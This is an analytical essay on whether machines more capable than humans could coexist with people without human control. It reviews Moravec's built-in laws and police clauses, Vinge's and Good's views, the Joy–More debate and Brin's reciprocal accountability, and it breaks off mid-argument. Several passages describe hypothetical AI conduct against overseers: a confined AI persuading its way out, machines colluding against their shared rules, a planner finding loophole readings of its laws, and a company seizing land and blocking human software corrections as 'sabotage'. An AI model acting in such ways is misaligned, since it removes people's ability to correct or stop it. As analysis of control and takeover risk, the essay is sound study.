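# Whether machines that succeed humans can coexist with humanity without control

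## The question and what a stable coexistence would require

Coexistence without control is the idea that machines more capable than humans could live peaceably with one another and with people, even after people had lost the power to command them. Its supporters expect the machines to keep the peace through mutual policing. Each machine would watch the others, and together they would punish any that broke their shared rules, without waiting for humans to act. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early detailed version in *The Age of Robots* (1993), in which built-in "police" clauses oblige law-abiding robot companies to suppress outlaws together. The astrophysicist and novelist David Brin has since argued for a looser version he calls reciprocal accountability, where rivals keep one another honest by exposing each other's errors and wrongs.

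Succession means that machines surpass humans and replace them as the most capable and powerful beings. Human control means that people can direct, correct or shut down machines, even against the machines' own aims. Control can lapse without succession. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a small self-copying program, on the early internet and could not stop it. Moravec imagined some control surviving succession, with machines far cleverer than people still paying taxes set by human voters.

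Suppose machines become better than humans at everything that matters for power, including science, persuasion, planning and war, and people can no longer overrule them. The hard question is whether people could still live safely beside them.

### Control, a singleton, or many machines

Writers on the subject usually compare three arrangements. One is lasting human control, which sets no limit on how capable machines become but requires that people can redirect them or switch them off for as long as the machines exist. People must keep this ability even over systems that plan better than their overseers do.

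The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that no rival can challenge. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or one superintelligent machine. For humans living under a machine singleton, nearly everything would depend on the machine's goals, since no outside power could correct it.

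The remaining arrangement is a multipolar world, in which several powerful agents exist and none can dominate the rest. Such a world need not have any policing. Its members might be at war, or in an armed standoff with no common rules. The proposals of Moravec and Brin add mutual policing to this arrangement and rely on it in place of human control.

People have long disagreed about whether one machine or many would be safer. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted there eventually to be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. *The Polarity Problem*, a more recent philosophical paper, suggests that several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than one, because humans are less likely to lose all power where no single system holds it.

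The line between one machine and many is also less sharp than it looks. Good noticed that machines could exchange information far faster than a human committee can talk, and that with tight enough communication "it would be a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit by satellite and deciding to connect themselves into one, and he welcomed this as a possible route to world government. But such a merger would be a danger for anyone who relies on machines to check one another, because the merged machines could no longer do so. Bostrom counts a single moral code as a singleton if every agent adopts it, if the agents can enforce it on one another, and if it prescribes enough to steer the whole world's behaviour. A very successful system of mutual policing might fit that description. The number of machines therefore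 matters less than whether any of them could still refuse to go along with the rest and survive.

### Peace among the machines and peace with humans

Arguments for mutual policing tend to treat three claims as one: that the machines would keep the peace among themselves, that this peace would include humans, and that it would last through many generations of machines, each designed by the one before. These claims need separate arguments, because the strong can keep the peace among themselves and still exclude everyone else.

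Between 1871 and 1914, Europe's great powers divided up nearly all of Africa without going to war with one another. In the winter of 1884–85, fourteen states met in Berlin and agreed on how to claim African territory without fighting over it. A power that took a new stretch of coast had to notify the other signatories, so that they could object, and had to establish real authority there. No African ruler had a seat at the conference. The system kept the peace among the claimants tolerably well, and when British and French troops met at Fashoda on the Nile in 1898, the two governments settled the matter without a war. The Berlin agreement also bound its signatories to watch over the preservation of the "native tribes", but none of them had much reason to enforce this. In the Congo Free State, which Leopold II of Belgium ruled as a personal possession, forced rubber collection and the violence,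 hunger and disease that came with it killed enormous numbers of people before the Belgian state took over in 1908.

When a strong party wants what its neighbour has but holds back, it is usually because the neighbour can fight back or because others would step in to defend it. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896 and kept its independence, but most African states could not fight back hard enough against European colonisers. They depended on a third party stepping in, and for decades no power did. Humans living beside machines that outclass them in everything would, by definition, be unable to fight back. Their safety would depend on some machines restraining others for the sake of people who could offer little in return.

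*Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines*, an essay on ways to keep such systems in check, expresses this worry by comparing machines that monitor each other to wolves trusted to keep one another away from sheep. The comparison assumes part of its conclusion, because wolves have no rules about sheep, whereas people will build the first machines and could give them rules about humans. Still, defenders of mutual policing do need to explain why the machines would care about breaches that harm only humans.

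The peace of 1871 ended in 1914, when the same great powers, most of them under the same dynasties, went to war with one another. Machines would have a further difficulty in making peace last, one that human states do not face in the same form. Children inherit most of their basic dispositions from their parents, and nobody chooses them from scratch. A machine that designs its successor might give it quite different aims, on purpose or by mistake. An agreement among today's machines would bind tomorrow's only if the designers passed it on and the new machines had their own reasons to keep it.

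### Good, Vinge and Minsky

The idea that machines might succeed humans is older than the proposals for living with the result. Its most quoted modern source is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, thought that "the survival of man" depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought this would more likely than not begin within the twentieth century. He also expected that people would soon drop out of the design process,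 since later machines would "all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines", and he declined to guess what principles those machines would devise. This raises the problem of whether any rules could last through generations of machines, which Good did not pursue.

Good forecast that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium that March, and rejected the condition. He thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and he thought nobody could prevent it if it was possible at all. He argued that every advance in automation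 brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

Vinge then considered the two obvious ways of keeping control. The first is to lock the machine up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. This was the easy case, a humanlike mind running fast, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He distinguished it from a mind of a different order, because a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. The second way is to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge objected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than machines without them, so competition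 among humans would favour the dangerous models. Three months after the symposium, Moravec published a plan that relies on built-in rules.

If people could neither prevent superhuman machines nor confine them, Vinge thought, they would have to hope for decent treatment. He looked to how humans treat animals for a guide to what that might mean, and was not reassured. Humans could go extinct, or, perhaps worse, minds of roughly human ability could be kept as components of larger systems, some of them doing nothing but processing signals. He contrasted this with a rule that he credited to Good and called the Meta-Golden Rule: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had written it. He loved the idea, but said most of his friends did not believe it, since "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

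Kindness among equals can benefit the giver because the other party can return it or withhold it. A much weaker party, such as a rabbit, can do neither. One possible incentive for the stronger party, which Vinge did not spell out, is that every machine would expect to meet something stronger one day that will judge how it treated those weaker than itself. A machine with that expectation would have a selfish reason to treat humans well. It would need to believe that its superiors will care about its record, and those superiors would need the same belief about theirs. Vinge offered the rule as a glimmer of an ethics for such a world, without claiming that anyone would follow it.

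Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, saw little sense in thinking about succession in terms of "us" and "them". In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), he expected people to replace worn-out organs with artificial ones, then add capacity to their brains, and finally replace their brains entirely, gradually becoming machines. He adopted Moravec's phrase "mind-children" for future machines, and he answered his title's question with "Yes, but they will be our children."

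Minsky's answer offers no scheme for coexistence. People who exchange flesh for machinery may not need one, so the question is mostly about those who refuse, and his answer leaves them out. He had evidence that there might be many of them. When he tried his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters seemed to feel that human life spans were already too long. These informal polls were about long life, not about exchanging flesh for machinery, but they hardly suggest that everyone would make the change. Vinge also recognized that some people would not change. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans would become their own successors, and he could only hope that "those who remained unaltered" would be treated benignly.

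Minsky also thought designers could make mind-children that think a million times faster than humans do, so that half a minute might seem to them as long as a year. They would experience the equivalent of the forty-three years between 1871 and 1914 in about 23 minutes. Their agreements need not break down a million times faster, since factories and ships take time to build however fast the planners think. Still, an agreement that lasted a human lifetime could span a very long history for the machines that made it.

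### What the arrangement needs

Vinge and Minsky left open what would have to be true for machines not under human command to keep a peace that includes humans. Later proposals rest on six components. None of them has to be perfect, because coexistence without control has to be compared with lasting human control, which has weak points of its own.

1. The machines need rules, and something that makes the rules bind. Moravec would write the law into the minds of robot companies, so that they have no wish to break it.

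2. They need detection and punishment. Machines have to notice when another machine breaks a rule, even if it is trying to hide the breach, and the penalty has to be heavy enough to put others off. Brin's case rests mostly on this part.

3. There has to be a balance of power. The law-abiding machines together must be able to defeat a rogue, meaning a machine or machine-run company that acts outside the rules the others keep, and they must be able to stop any one of them from making itself a singleton. Much depends here on how costly attack is compared with defence.

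4. The machines must not side together against the rules. If those meant to check one another start to cooperate in breaking them, which is called collusion, then a large number of watchers gives no more protection than one.

5. Humans need a protected place under the rules, with some machine that has both the strength and a reason to defend it. As the partition of Africa suggests, a clause on paper is not enough.

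6. The rules have to last. Machines will change and will build other machines, and their aims may shift a little each time. This gradual change, known as value drift, could empty the rules of their meaning without any machine ever openly breaking them.

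## Moravec's plan: laws built into robot companies

Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, pictured machines moving production into space, leaving the Earth as a nature preserve and paying for its upkeep. He also expected these machines to develop purposes of their own as people handed them more decisions, but he gave no reason why they would then go on paying. Two years later, in *The Age of Robots*, he gave a reason, which was that people would write the obligation into the machines' motives while they still could. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, repeated the plan almost word for word and said more bluntly that, to keep the human paradise running, it would be "essential to keep fully automated companies cooperating".

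### Companies without workers, people without jobs

The plan concerns companies more than individual robots. Companies are already artificial legal persons, with the right to own property and make contracts. They have no right to life, since a competitor can ruin a company and a court can dissolve it. A government can also fine a company or restrict what it does, even if it has no human staff to imprison. Moravec needed no new legal category for his machines, because a company would remain the same legal person, subject to the same laws, as robots took over its factory floor, then its offices and finally its management.

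People would be in a harder position, because they would have no wages. In today's economy, farm and factory workers spend part of their pay on services, and service workers spend what they earn on food and goods. Robots would not buy services, so money would pile up in the automated industries. In the extreme case, the robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford. Shareholders would still collect dividends, but Moravec doubted that a voting majority would tolerate a small class of hereditary owners. He mentioned a proposal from the early 1980s by James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries.

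Moravec proposed supporting people through the American social security system, which already moves income from workers to retired people. He expected the system to need a subsidy once the baby boomers retired. Legislators could fund it by taxing robot industries, then gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He wanted to keep the word "pension" because the money would support the long retirement of the whole "original-model human race".

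In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Dike Blair asked Moravec whether anyone could control the greed of the robot industries. Moravec answered that the plan needed "a little bit of human collusion". He meant international rules, made by something like the United Nations or the World Bank, requiring any robot company that settled in a country to pay taxes to the people living there. He had reason to want such rules, since he expected people to scatter into small self-governing "tribes" that would set their own taxes, and a tribe that taxed too heavily would drive its companies away and lose the revenue.

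On Earth, taxes would be a company's largest expense, and most of its income would come from human customers. Moravec welcomed this because only companies that offered things people wanted would survive. But the customers' money would come from those taxes, so human buying power would depend entirely on the tax law. If the companies all stopped paying together, they would lose their customers' spending but save the same amount in tax, so they would have no market incentive to start again.

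### How the law gets into the machine

The plan relies on a part that Moravec called a conditioning module. He first described it for household robots. In his 1991 account, a robot has several ways of doing each step of a task, and each way has a weight, a number for how desirable it is. For example, a robot chopping beef in a cramped kitchen keeps banging its elbow. A small "pain" program detects the collisions and lowers the weight on using that arm, so the robot gradually switches to the other arm. A "pleasure" program raises weights when a job goes well. Later robots would learn by running the same trials in a simulation of the kitchen.

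An automated company would work in the same way on a much larger scale. Very powerful reasoning and simulation modules would draw up plans and predict their outcomes. Much simpler modules would score those outcomes as good or bad, and the company would pursue whatever scored well. Because the scoring modules would shape the character of the whole company, Moravec proposed building the law into them. His model was Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect itself, in that order of priority. Moravec wanted something far more elaborate, perhaps all of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions and weights to settle conflicts between provisions.

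Unlike ordinary law enforcement, laws built into a company don't depend on catching it, which matters a great deal when the company is cleverer than the police. Suppose an ordinary company can gain *g* by breaking a rule, faces a fine *f*, and has a probability *p* of being caught. If it cares only about money, it will break the rule whenever *g* is greater than *p* × *f*, so fines barely deter a company clever enough to bring *p* close to zero. In Moravec's company, the penalty is part of the score the company tries to maximize. If *w* is the weight on obeying the rule, the company breaks it only when *g* is greater than *w*, whatever the chance of detection. Moravec therefore expected such companies to have "no desire to cheat".

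Someone still has to choose *w*. If it is finite, a large enough gain will outweigh it. If it is infinite, the company can hardly act, because almost any large project carries a small chance of breaking a law, and two absolute rules may conflict. Moravec's phrase "relative weightings" suggests finite numbers.

Moravec also admitted that the companies might sometimes interpret the laws creatively. The design makes this likely, because it has a very powerful planner search for outcomes that satisfy a very simple judge. The harder the planner searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, as tax lawyers already do. Moravec proposed a period of tuning, in which people would adjust the built-in laws until the companies followed their intended spirit. But someone would have to recognise a bad interpretation first, and the planner may be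 much better at defending it than any human is at finding the flaw.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999), in *Robots in Social Positions (Plus Intelligent Environments)*, raised a different objection to built-in laws like these. Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, was answering a correspondent on a futurist mailing list who thought designers could imprint a moral code that no robot could revoke. He replied that nothing able to learn can have an irrevocable code. A robot that works in the real world has to learn to recognise what is in front of it, so a rule that protects humans depends on what the robot has learned to count as human. If that category shifts, the robot's behaviour changes even if the wording of the rule does not. He also asked what the robot would do when its rules contradicted one another.

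Yudkowsky's argument rules out a guarantee against such failures, but it does not show how often they would happen. Moravec never promised a guarantee. He thought properly adjusted companies would be extraordinarily trustworthy, even "happy to die to ensure their legality", but he still expected a few to go wrong.

### Police clauses and antitrust clauses

A company could become a rogue through accident, unintended interactions between its parts, or human malice. Moravec described the result as an entity "with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals". He proposed a police clause in the core laws that would lead law-abiding companies to suppress a rogue together, by refusing it services or, if necessary, by force. He suggested that the clause might later cover dangers from machines elsewhere in the solar system and so become a planetary defence.

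Human alliances often fail to act against an outlaw because each member would like to leave the work to the others. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations imposed sanctions but left out oil, and Italy had conquered the country by the following May. Moravec's companies would want to act against an outlaw just as they would want to pay their taxes. If the weights were right, no company would be tempted to stand aside, which is probably the strongest feature of the plan.

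The antitrust clauses would limit collusion and cause an overgrown company to divide into competing ones. Moravec wanted the companies to be numerous and diverse. The clauses would also support the police clause, since law-abiding companies can suppress an outlaw only if no company has grown stronger than the rest combined. A company with the antitrust clauses in its scoring modules would find further growth undesirable and split voluntarily, without needing a court order.

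The two clauses are in tension because one requires rival companies to act together against a member of their own market, while the other forbids most joint action among rivals. From outside, a boycott of an outlaw looks much like a cartel's boycott of an unwelcome competitor. The companies would need a rule for telling the two kinds of boycott apart, and a planner looking for creative interpretations would have reason to start with that rule.

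### Limits on people

Moravec expected prosperity to remove most causes of human violence. He thought an ordinary person could do little harm in a world where cheap robots served as sentries, detectives and bodyguards, and robot doctors could rebuild the dead from fragments or digital recordings. He saw the danger in what people might buy, so the built-in laws would have to limit which powers companies could sell to people, as well as forbid companies to take part in mayhem directly.

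In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had speculated that a person could become a machine by having every part of the body and brain replaced with artificial parts, while remaining the same person. Such a person could grow as powerful as a company but would have no built-in laws, because corporate law is built into companies, not people. He thought an outright ban would drive people to convert in secret and lead to very ugly confrontations when others found out. Without any restriction, though, transformed humans might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident.

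Moravec proposed exile as a compromise. People on Earth could improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human, including police protection, the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive complete freedom in space and enough money to set up a comfortable home there. Moravec imagined that voters might allow a small hedge, in which one copy of a person, altered to prefer staying, remained on Earth while a bolder copy left. The exiles would join former company divisions in space, beyond the reach of Earth's laws. He called both groups Exes.

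### A company that starts seizing resources

Suppose a copper company has been fully automated and obedient for twenty years, and uses a learned program to determine whether a piece of land has an owner. After an update, the program starts treating land as ownerless whenever its registration has lapsed. The company's planner then finds a great deal of cheap ore, and the company takes over some farms, a village's water supply and a rival's idle mine. It does not aim to break the law, and it judges these takeovers legal because it classifies the land as ownerless.

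If a robot company seized a rival's mine, the rival would notice first and nearby villagers soon afterwards. The tax office would see nothing wrong, since the company's profits would have risen and it would have paid tax on them. In Moravec's paper, sentries and detectives guard against mischief by people, and no company has the job of inspecting other companies. A seizure that hurt no company and no nearby human, such as the seizure of a patch of seabed or remote desert, might go unnoticed for a long time.

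Humans then have the first chance to act. Their government can fine the company or order its dissolution. It can also correct the company's software directly, since Moravec expected people to keep the power to intrude into it. That would be the easiest remedy, and it would probably work while the company still accepted corrections. But a company that classifies its own conduct as lawful might treat an unexpected change to its software as sabotage and block it.

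If it did, the police clause would apply, and companies that sell the copper company electricity, spare parts and transport would stop. A business that bought everything it needed might shut down within days. One that had already seized power stations and machine shops could carry on, and the others would have to use force or hire a company that could.

The plan includes no body that declares a company an outlaw, so each company would have to judge from its own reading of the law. The copper company might conclude that its rival was obstructing lawful mining, and its police clause would then require it to suppress the rival. Other companies could join either side in good faith, which would lead to a war even though all the machines were trying to obey the law.

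A shared mistake would be worse. If every company received the same version of corporate law and the same program for recognising ownership, an update that misled one would mislead them all, and none would recognise the seizure of the farms as an offence. The antitrust clauses would ensure that there were many companies, but not that they interpreted the law independently. Designers could give each company a different version, written by a different team, but the companies would then disagree more often about borderline cases, which would raise the risk of a war in which each side believed it was enforcing the law.

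Even if the law-abiding companies defeated the outlaw decisively, the one that had supplied most of the force would end up better armed than its neighbours, and perhaps with new mines. The antitrust clause would then require its breakup, even though it had just helped everyone. The law-abiding companies might also lose, depending on how fast the outlaw had grown and whether attack took fewer resources than defence.

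### How much control the humans keep

In this example, as in the whole plan, humans act first and the machines police one another only if the humans fail. Moravec saw no reason to give robots the vote, which he called one of the very few advantages humans would retain. Human voters would set the taxes and the laws. In his view, the main political task of the next century would be to keep the robot industries supporting their pensioners. The robots would keep advancing, but he thought the tools for controlling them would also become more powerful.

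Moravec expected people to have few qualms about keeping superior minds in what he called "disenfranchised bondage". Enslaving humans takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance because it conflicts with their inherited needs. But designers could build robots that enjoyed their role, and Moravec cited worker insects and self-sacrificing mothers as examples that evolution had produced. Whether the arrangement would be safe is a separate question from whether it is decent to build a mind that enjoys serving.

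In Moravec's plan, human voters on Earth would control the robot companies by passing laws, changing software and dissolving companies. The police clause is full mutual policing, because the companies would carry it out without waiting for human orders, but he offered it as a safeguard for a system that humans still governed. People who cite Moravec as an early advocate of coexistence without control are therefore partly mistaken, because only his Exes in space would live entirely without human control.

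The voters might, however, find their powers hard to use. Moravec expected companies to build increasingly accurate models of human psychology to win customers, and to manipulate people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". These same people would write the companies' laws. He described the manipulation as an effect of salesmanship, and did not suggest that companies would try to influence votes. A built-in law could forbid them to try, but it would be hard to draft, because a company allowed to make people happier with its products will also make them more inclined to keep its taxes low.

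If humans could no longer use their votes or access the software, the rest of Moravec's plan could continue. The companies would still want to obey the laws as they last stood, including those on pensions, and would still suppress outlaws and divide when they grew too large. This part of the plan supports the case for coexistence without control, but it would lack the tuning Moravec thought necessary. Nobody outside the companies could correct a creative interpretation of the laws, and a drafting error that voters had not caught in time would remain unless the machines chose to repair it.

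### Platt's objection

In *Superhumanism*, an interview published in *Wired* in October 1995, Charles Platt suggested to Moravec that robot companies that had to compete with one another might steal and cheat on their taxes, since businesses already hunt for loopholes in regulations. Moravec admitted that a malfunction could always produce a rogue corporation, and pointed to the police and antitrust clauses. Platt objected that Moravec was adding a second set of rules because robots might break the first, and that the system still looked fundamentally unstable.

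"It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and said everything would depend on how people created it. He thought each age has an activity that attracts its best minds, and that in the twenty-first century it would be writing the laws for these machines and getting them to work. He called this the most important thing humanity would ever do.

A second set of rules can be a reasonable precaution, just as engineers often add a backup to a system that may fail. If the main system and its backup each fail once in a thousand uses, for unrelated reasons, both will fail together about once in a million. But if one cause disables both, they will fail together about once in a thousand uses, and the backup adds almost nothing.

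Moravec's police clause has some of this independence. It operates inside other companies, so if a fault is confined to one company, the rest can still stop the rogue, and Platt's objection has little force. But the same people would write both sets of rules, and the same kind of planner would interpret them. Platt's objection holds for a mistake in the shared law, which would disable the rule and its backup together.

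Moravec's plan is harder to use without human control because it relies on human lawmakers to keep correcting it. An unstable system can work for a long time with such correction, as a bicycle does with a cyclist. Even with the lawmakers' help, Moravec did not promise that the plan would work permanently. He told Platt that humanity would probably not last long once machines in space, free of all law, turned their attention to the Earth. He did not regard this as a disaster, because he thought of the robots as humanity's continuation.

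### Joy's alarm and More's answer

Moravec restated his ideas in a book, *Robot* (1999), which alarmed Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In a *Wired* essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quoted Moravec's view that governments could tax the robots to support people in high style, "perhaps for a long while". Joy called the picture a textbook dystopia. He also reported that Moravec thought the main human job in the coming century would be to secure the cooperation of the robot industries by passing laws that made them "nice".

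Joy was disturbed to find that Moravec's book seemed to support an argument by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, a mathematician who had killed three people with bombs. Joy thought Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in one passage of his manifesto. Kaczynski had predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decided better, until society became too complex for people to run. Nobody could then switch the machines off, because doing so would amount to suicide. In the same way, Moravec's voters could hold the legal right to dissolve any company and still be unable to dissolve the companies that fed them.

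Joy had also learned from a career of trying to build reliable software that people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. That experience counts heavily against Moravec's plan, because Moravec had said that everything depended on the design. Joy doubted, too, that people could build shields against dangerous machines. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the Earth, made of tiny machines that would hunt down harmful ones. Joy replied that nothing could stop such a system from attacking the living world, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body, and he thought shields against robots would have similar difficulties. He asserted this briefly and did not work it out. The copper company example shows how police clauses could create the same danger, since machines strong enough to crush a rogue could also crush a lawful company that they had misjudged.

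Joy concluded that the only realistic alternative was relinquishment, meaning that humanity would agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies and would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by the international conventions against biological and chemical weapons. He accepted that checking compliance would be harder with robotics, because it has so many commercial uses and companies guard their secrets.

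Max More, a philosopher who led a group of technological optimists called the Extropy Institute, answered Joy within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). More knew Moravec's work well, having edited the 1994 conference proceedings that included Moravec's paper. He thought relinquishment was unworkable, because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them medicine, wealth and military strength. If only some gave them up, the responsible would disarm and leave these technologies to the ruthless. Joy's own example supports More, since the Soviet Union joined the convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to develop them. More also thought relinquishment was unethical, because it would leave billions of people to suffer from diseases that the technologies might cure.

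More agreed with Joy that runaway superintelligence was a real danger, and he called for preventive measures against rogue AIs without saying what they should be. He disagreed with both Joy and Moravec about people's place in the future. He called Moravec's view of the future the most frightening available, and rejected "Moravec's apartheid of human and machine". He preferred the forecast of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which people gradually add computing and robotic technology to themselves and become superintelligent too. He thought humans should absorb each advance as it came, in their bodies and organisations, so that the world never divided into "us" and "them".

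The criticism is right that the exile rule has a real weakness. Moravec lets minds either grow without limit or live on Earth, but not both, so everyone who lives on Earth must depend forever on laws inside machines they cannot match. People who grew along with the machines would have some bargaining power of their own.

But Moravec's reason for the rule applies equally to More's proposal, because a greatly enhanced human has no built-in law and may be as dangerous as any rogue company. More hoped that people would use the new technologies to understand and refine their own emotions, and that the power to change themselves would protect them from being corrupted by power. That might work for those who want to become better people, but it offers no protection against someone who wants to become stronger and is content with their character.

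More's proposal would also affect people who choose to remain as they are. Under the exile rule, they would hold every vote on Earth, though those votes might give them little power. Without the rule, they would share the electorate with people who had merged with machines and companies, and might soon need those people's votes to keep their own pensions.

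## How machines would detect and punish one another's breaches

David Brin expects Moravec's plan to write the law into the machines' own motives to fail. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he recalls that even Asimov's fictional robots eventually grow clever enough to interpret their Three Laws however they like, as lawyers might. He also thinks that thousands of years of priests and sages telling people to behave well improved ordinary people a little but never restrained the worst predators. He would rely instead on rivals who gain something by catching one another's breaches.

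Brin had made the case in 2009 in *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank. He argued that every mind deceives itself, and that no method a mind applies to itself will remove all its mistakes, though logic and self-doubt might cut them a hundredfold. Other people can often see the remaining mistakes, especially if they gain by pointing them out. Brin credits the Enlightenment with building markets, democracy, science and courts on this fact, and he expects machines to need the same treatment because they will have delusions too. He hoped people would one day look up and see "a great diversity of mega minds" arguing under civil rules and holding one another to account. He also argued for granting machines rights on practical grounds, since a machine with a stake in civilisation is more likely to join in the criticism.

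This argument works best for honest mistakes. A machine that wants to be right has reason to listen to a critic, much as a scientist may be grateful when a colleague finds an error before publication. But a machine that cheats on purpose already knows what it has done and will try to hide it. To deal with cheats, Brin needs more than open debate. Other machines must also know whom they are dealing with, have a reason to investigate, and be able to penalize the cheats they expose.

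Brin (2026) still calls reciprocal competition the only method that ever tamed human predators. His recent book *AiLIEN MINDS* has one chapter on the form AI should take and another on disputation, which he calls "our abrasive secret sauce".

### Separate individuals with names and homes

Rivals can hold one another to account only if they are separate. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (WIRED, 2023), Brin complained that nearly everyone who worries about AI imagines it in a form that rules out real rivalry.

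Many people assume that a few large organisations, such as Google or the Chinese state, will own and run the machines. Brin likens this to feudalism and fears that powerful people would use their machines to escape accountability. Others picture AI as a blob that copies itself across the internet, which Brin calls chaos because nobody could be held responsible. Still others expect all AI to merge into a single ruler like Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, leaving no rival to expose it. Brin also borrows a point from Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, that none of these forms could lead to citizenship for AI. Nobody could give a vote to an AI that obeys a bank, or run an election among voters who can make unlimited copies of themselves.

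Brin's objection to company-owned machines is his weakest. Companies already expose one another's faults, and he lists competition between corporations among the arenas that work. A Google machine might readily expose a Microsoft machine, but it would have no reason to expose Google. If the large companies all kept quiet about some shared practice, their machines would too.

Brin himself proposes that machines be separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered identity, or "true name" (a phrase from a 1981 story by Vernor Vinge), and a physical home, which he calls a Soul Kernel. The kernel is a core part of the program that stays in one particular piece of hardware, while the rest may run anywhere. Anyone dealing with the machine could query the kernel to confirm its identity. Weaker programs without kernels would need a registered machine to vouch for them. In a blog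 post that July, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) added that machines which grow and behave well should earn the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller ones that can go on competing fairly.

A medical AI might ask a records service for patients' files. The service queries the AI's kernel, confirms its identity and records the request under its name. Some months later a competing AI notices that patients' details are on sale, traces them to these requests and publishes its evidence. If the accusation proves correct, the accuser receives a reward, perhaps more memory or processing power. The offender may lose its kernel through a legal process, or because the owner of the computer that houses the kernel disowns the AI. Hospitals, insurers and other machines then refuse to deal with the offender. It has to find another host that the public trusts, offer a revised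 version of itself that seems more reliable, or operate as an outlaw.

Brin likes this boycott because it needs no legislation. Each customer and each machine can refuse unverified partners on its own, and such refusals could spread faster than any law. But whoever owns the computer that houses a machine's kernel has considerable power over that machine. If the owners are people, they have something close to an off switch, so the scheme keeps more human control than it first appears. If other machines own the computers, human control is gone, and the scheme depends on whether those machines use their power honestly.

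### Finding a breach, proving it and being paid for it

Brin would have machines detect breaches mainly because, he argues, soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs lying or cheating. He expects human regulators to fall behind, but machines of the same kind as the offenders can improve just as fast.

A machine that detects a breach must then convince others that it happened. Some breaches are easy to prove. A very clever machine might need a month to find a hidden back door in a rival's software, but once it publishes the password, anyone can check that it works. For breaches of this kind, machines policing one another could protect even people who understand almost nothing about how the machines work. Many other breaches leave no such proof. If one machine accuses another of subtly manipulating voters and the other denies it, anyone less intelligent than both has to decide which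 to believe.

The human institutions that Brin admires have referees for such disputes. A court can order a company to hand over its files and punish a witness who lies. Brin declines to design courts for machines, joking that he isn't qualified to judge gods. When a reader of his blog warned of an arms race between AIs and wrote that competitive games "need rules and referees", he agreed and said this was his point, since people use politics to settle such rules. Yet he also thinks that human politics moves much more slowly than AI. The referees would eventually have to be machines too, and someone would have to oversee them.

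He sees an advantage in not having to define bad behaviour in advance. The system would reward machines for exposing whatever people come to regard as harmful, so it could respond to wrongs no legislator had thought of. But a machine might lose its standing for conduct that no rule forbade at the time, which would give it less reason to trust the system.

Rewards give machines less reason to inspect one another as cheating becomes rarer. Suppose inspecting a rival uses 1 unit of computing, uncovers an existing breach half the time, and earns 100 units when it does. Inspection is then worthwhile only if more than one rival in fifty is cheating, because at that rate the expected reward is 0.02 × 0.5 × 100 = 1 unit. When cheating becomes rarer than that, the machines stop inspecting, which makes cheating safer again. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and cheating in it settles at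 a low level but never reaches zero.

A larger reward lowers that level but also makes inventing breaches more tempting. From the 1690s the English state paid £40 to people who secured the conviction of a highwayman. Jonathan Wild, London's most famous thief-taker, lived partly off such rewards while running his own network of thieves, and he informed on those who crossed him. He did this for years before he was hanged in 1725. Fines for false accusation would help, but they would also deter honest accusers who cannot be certain.

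### How much detection is enough

No system catches every cheat, but game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to work out how many it must catch to deter cheating. In each round, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 points and the other player gets none. In a single round, a player scores more by cheating, whatever the other player does.

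Repeated dealings can change this, because a player who cheats in one round may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. A player who is impatient or expects the dealings to end soon has a low *d*. Let *q* be the chance that others catch a cheat and punish it by never cooperating with it again.

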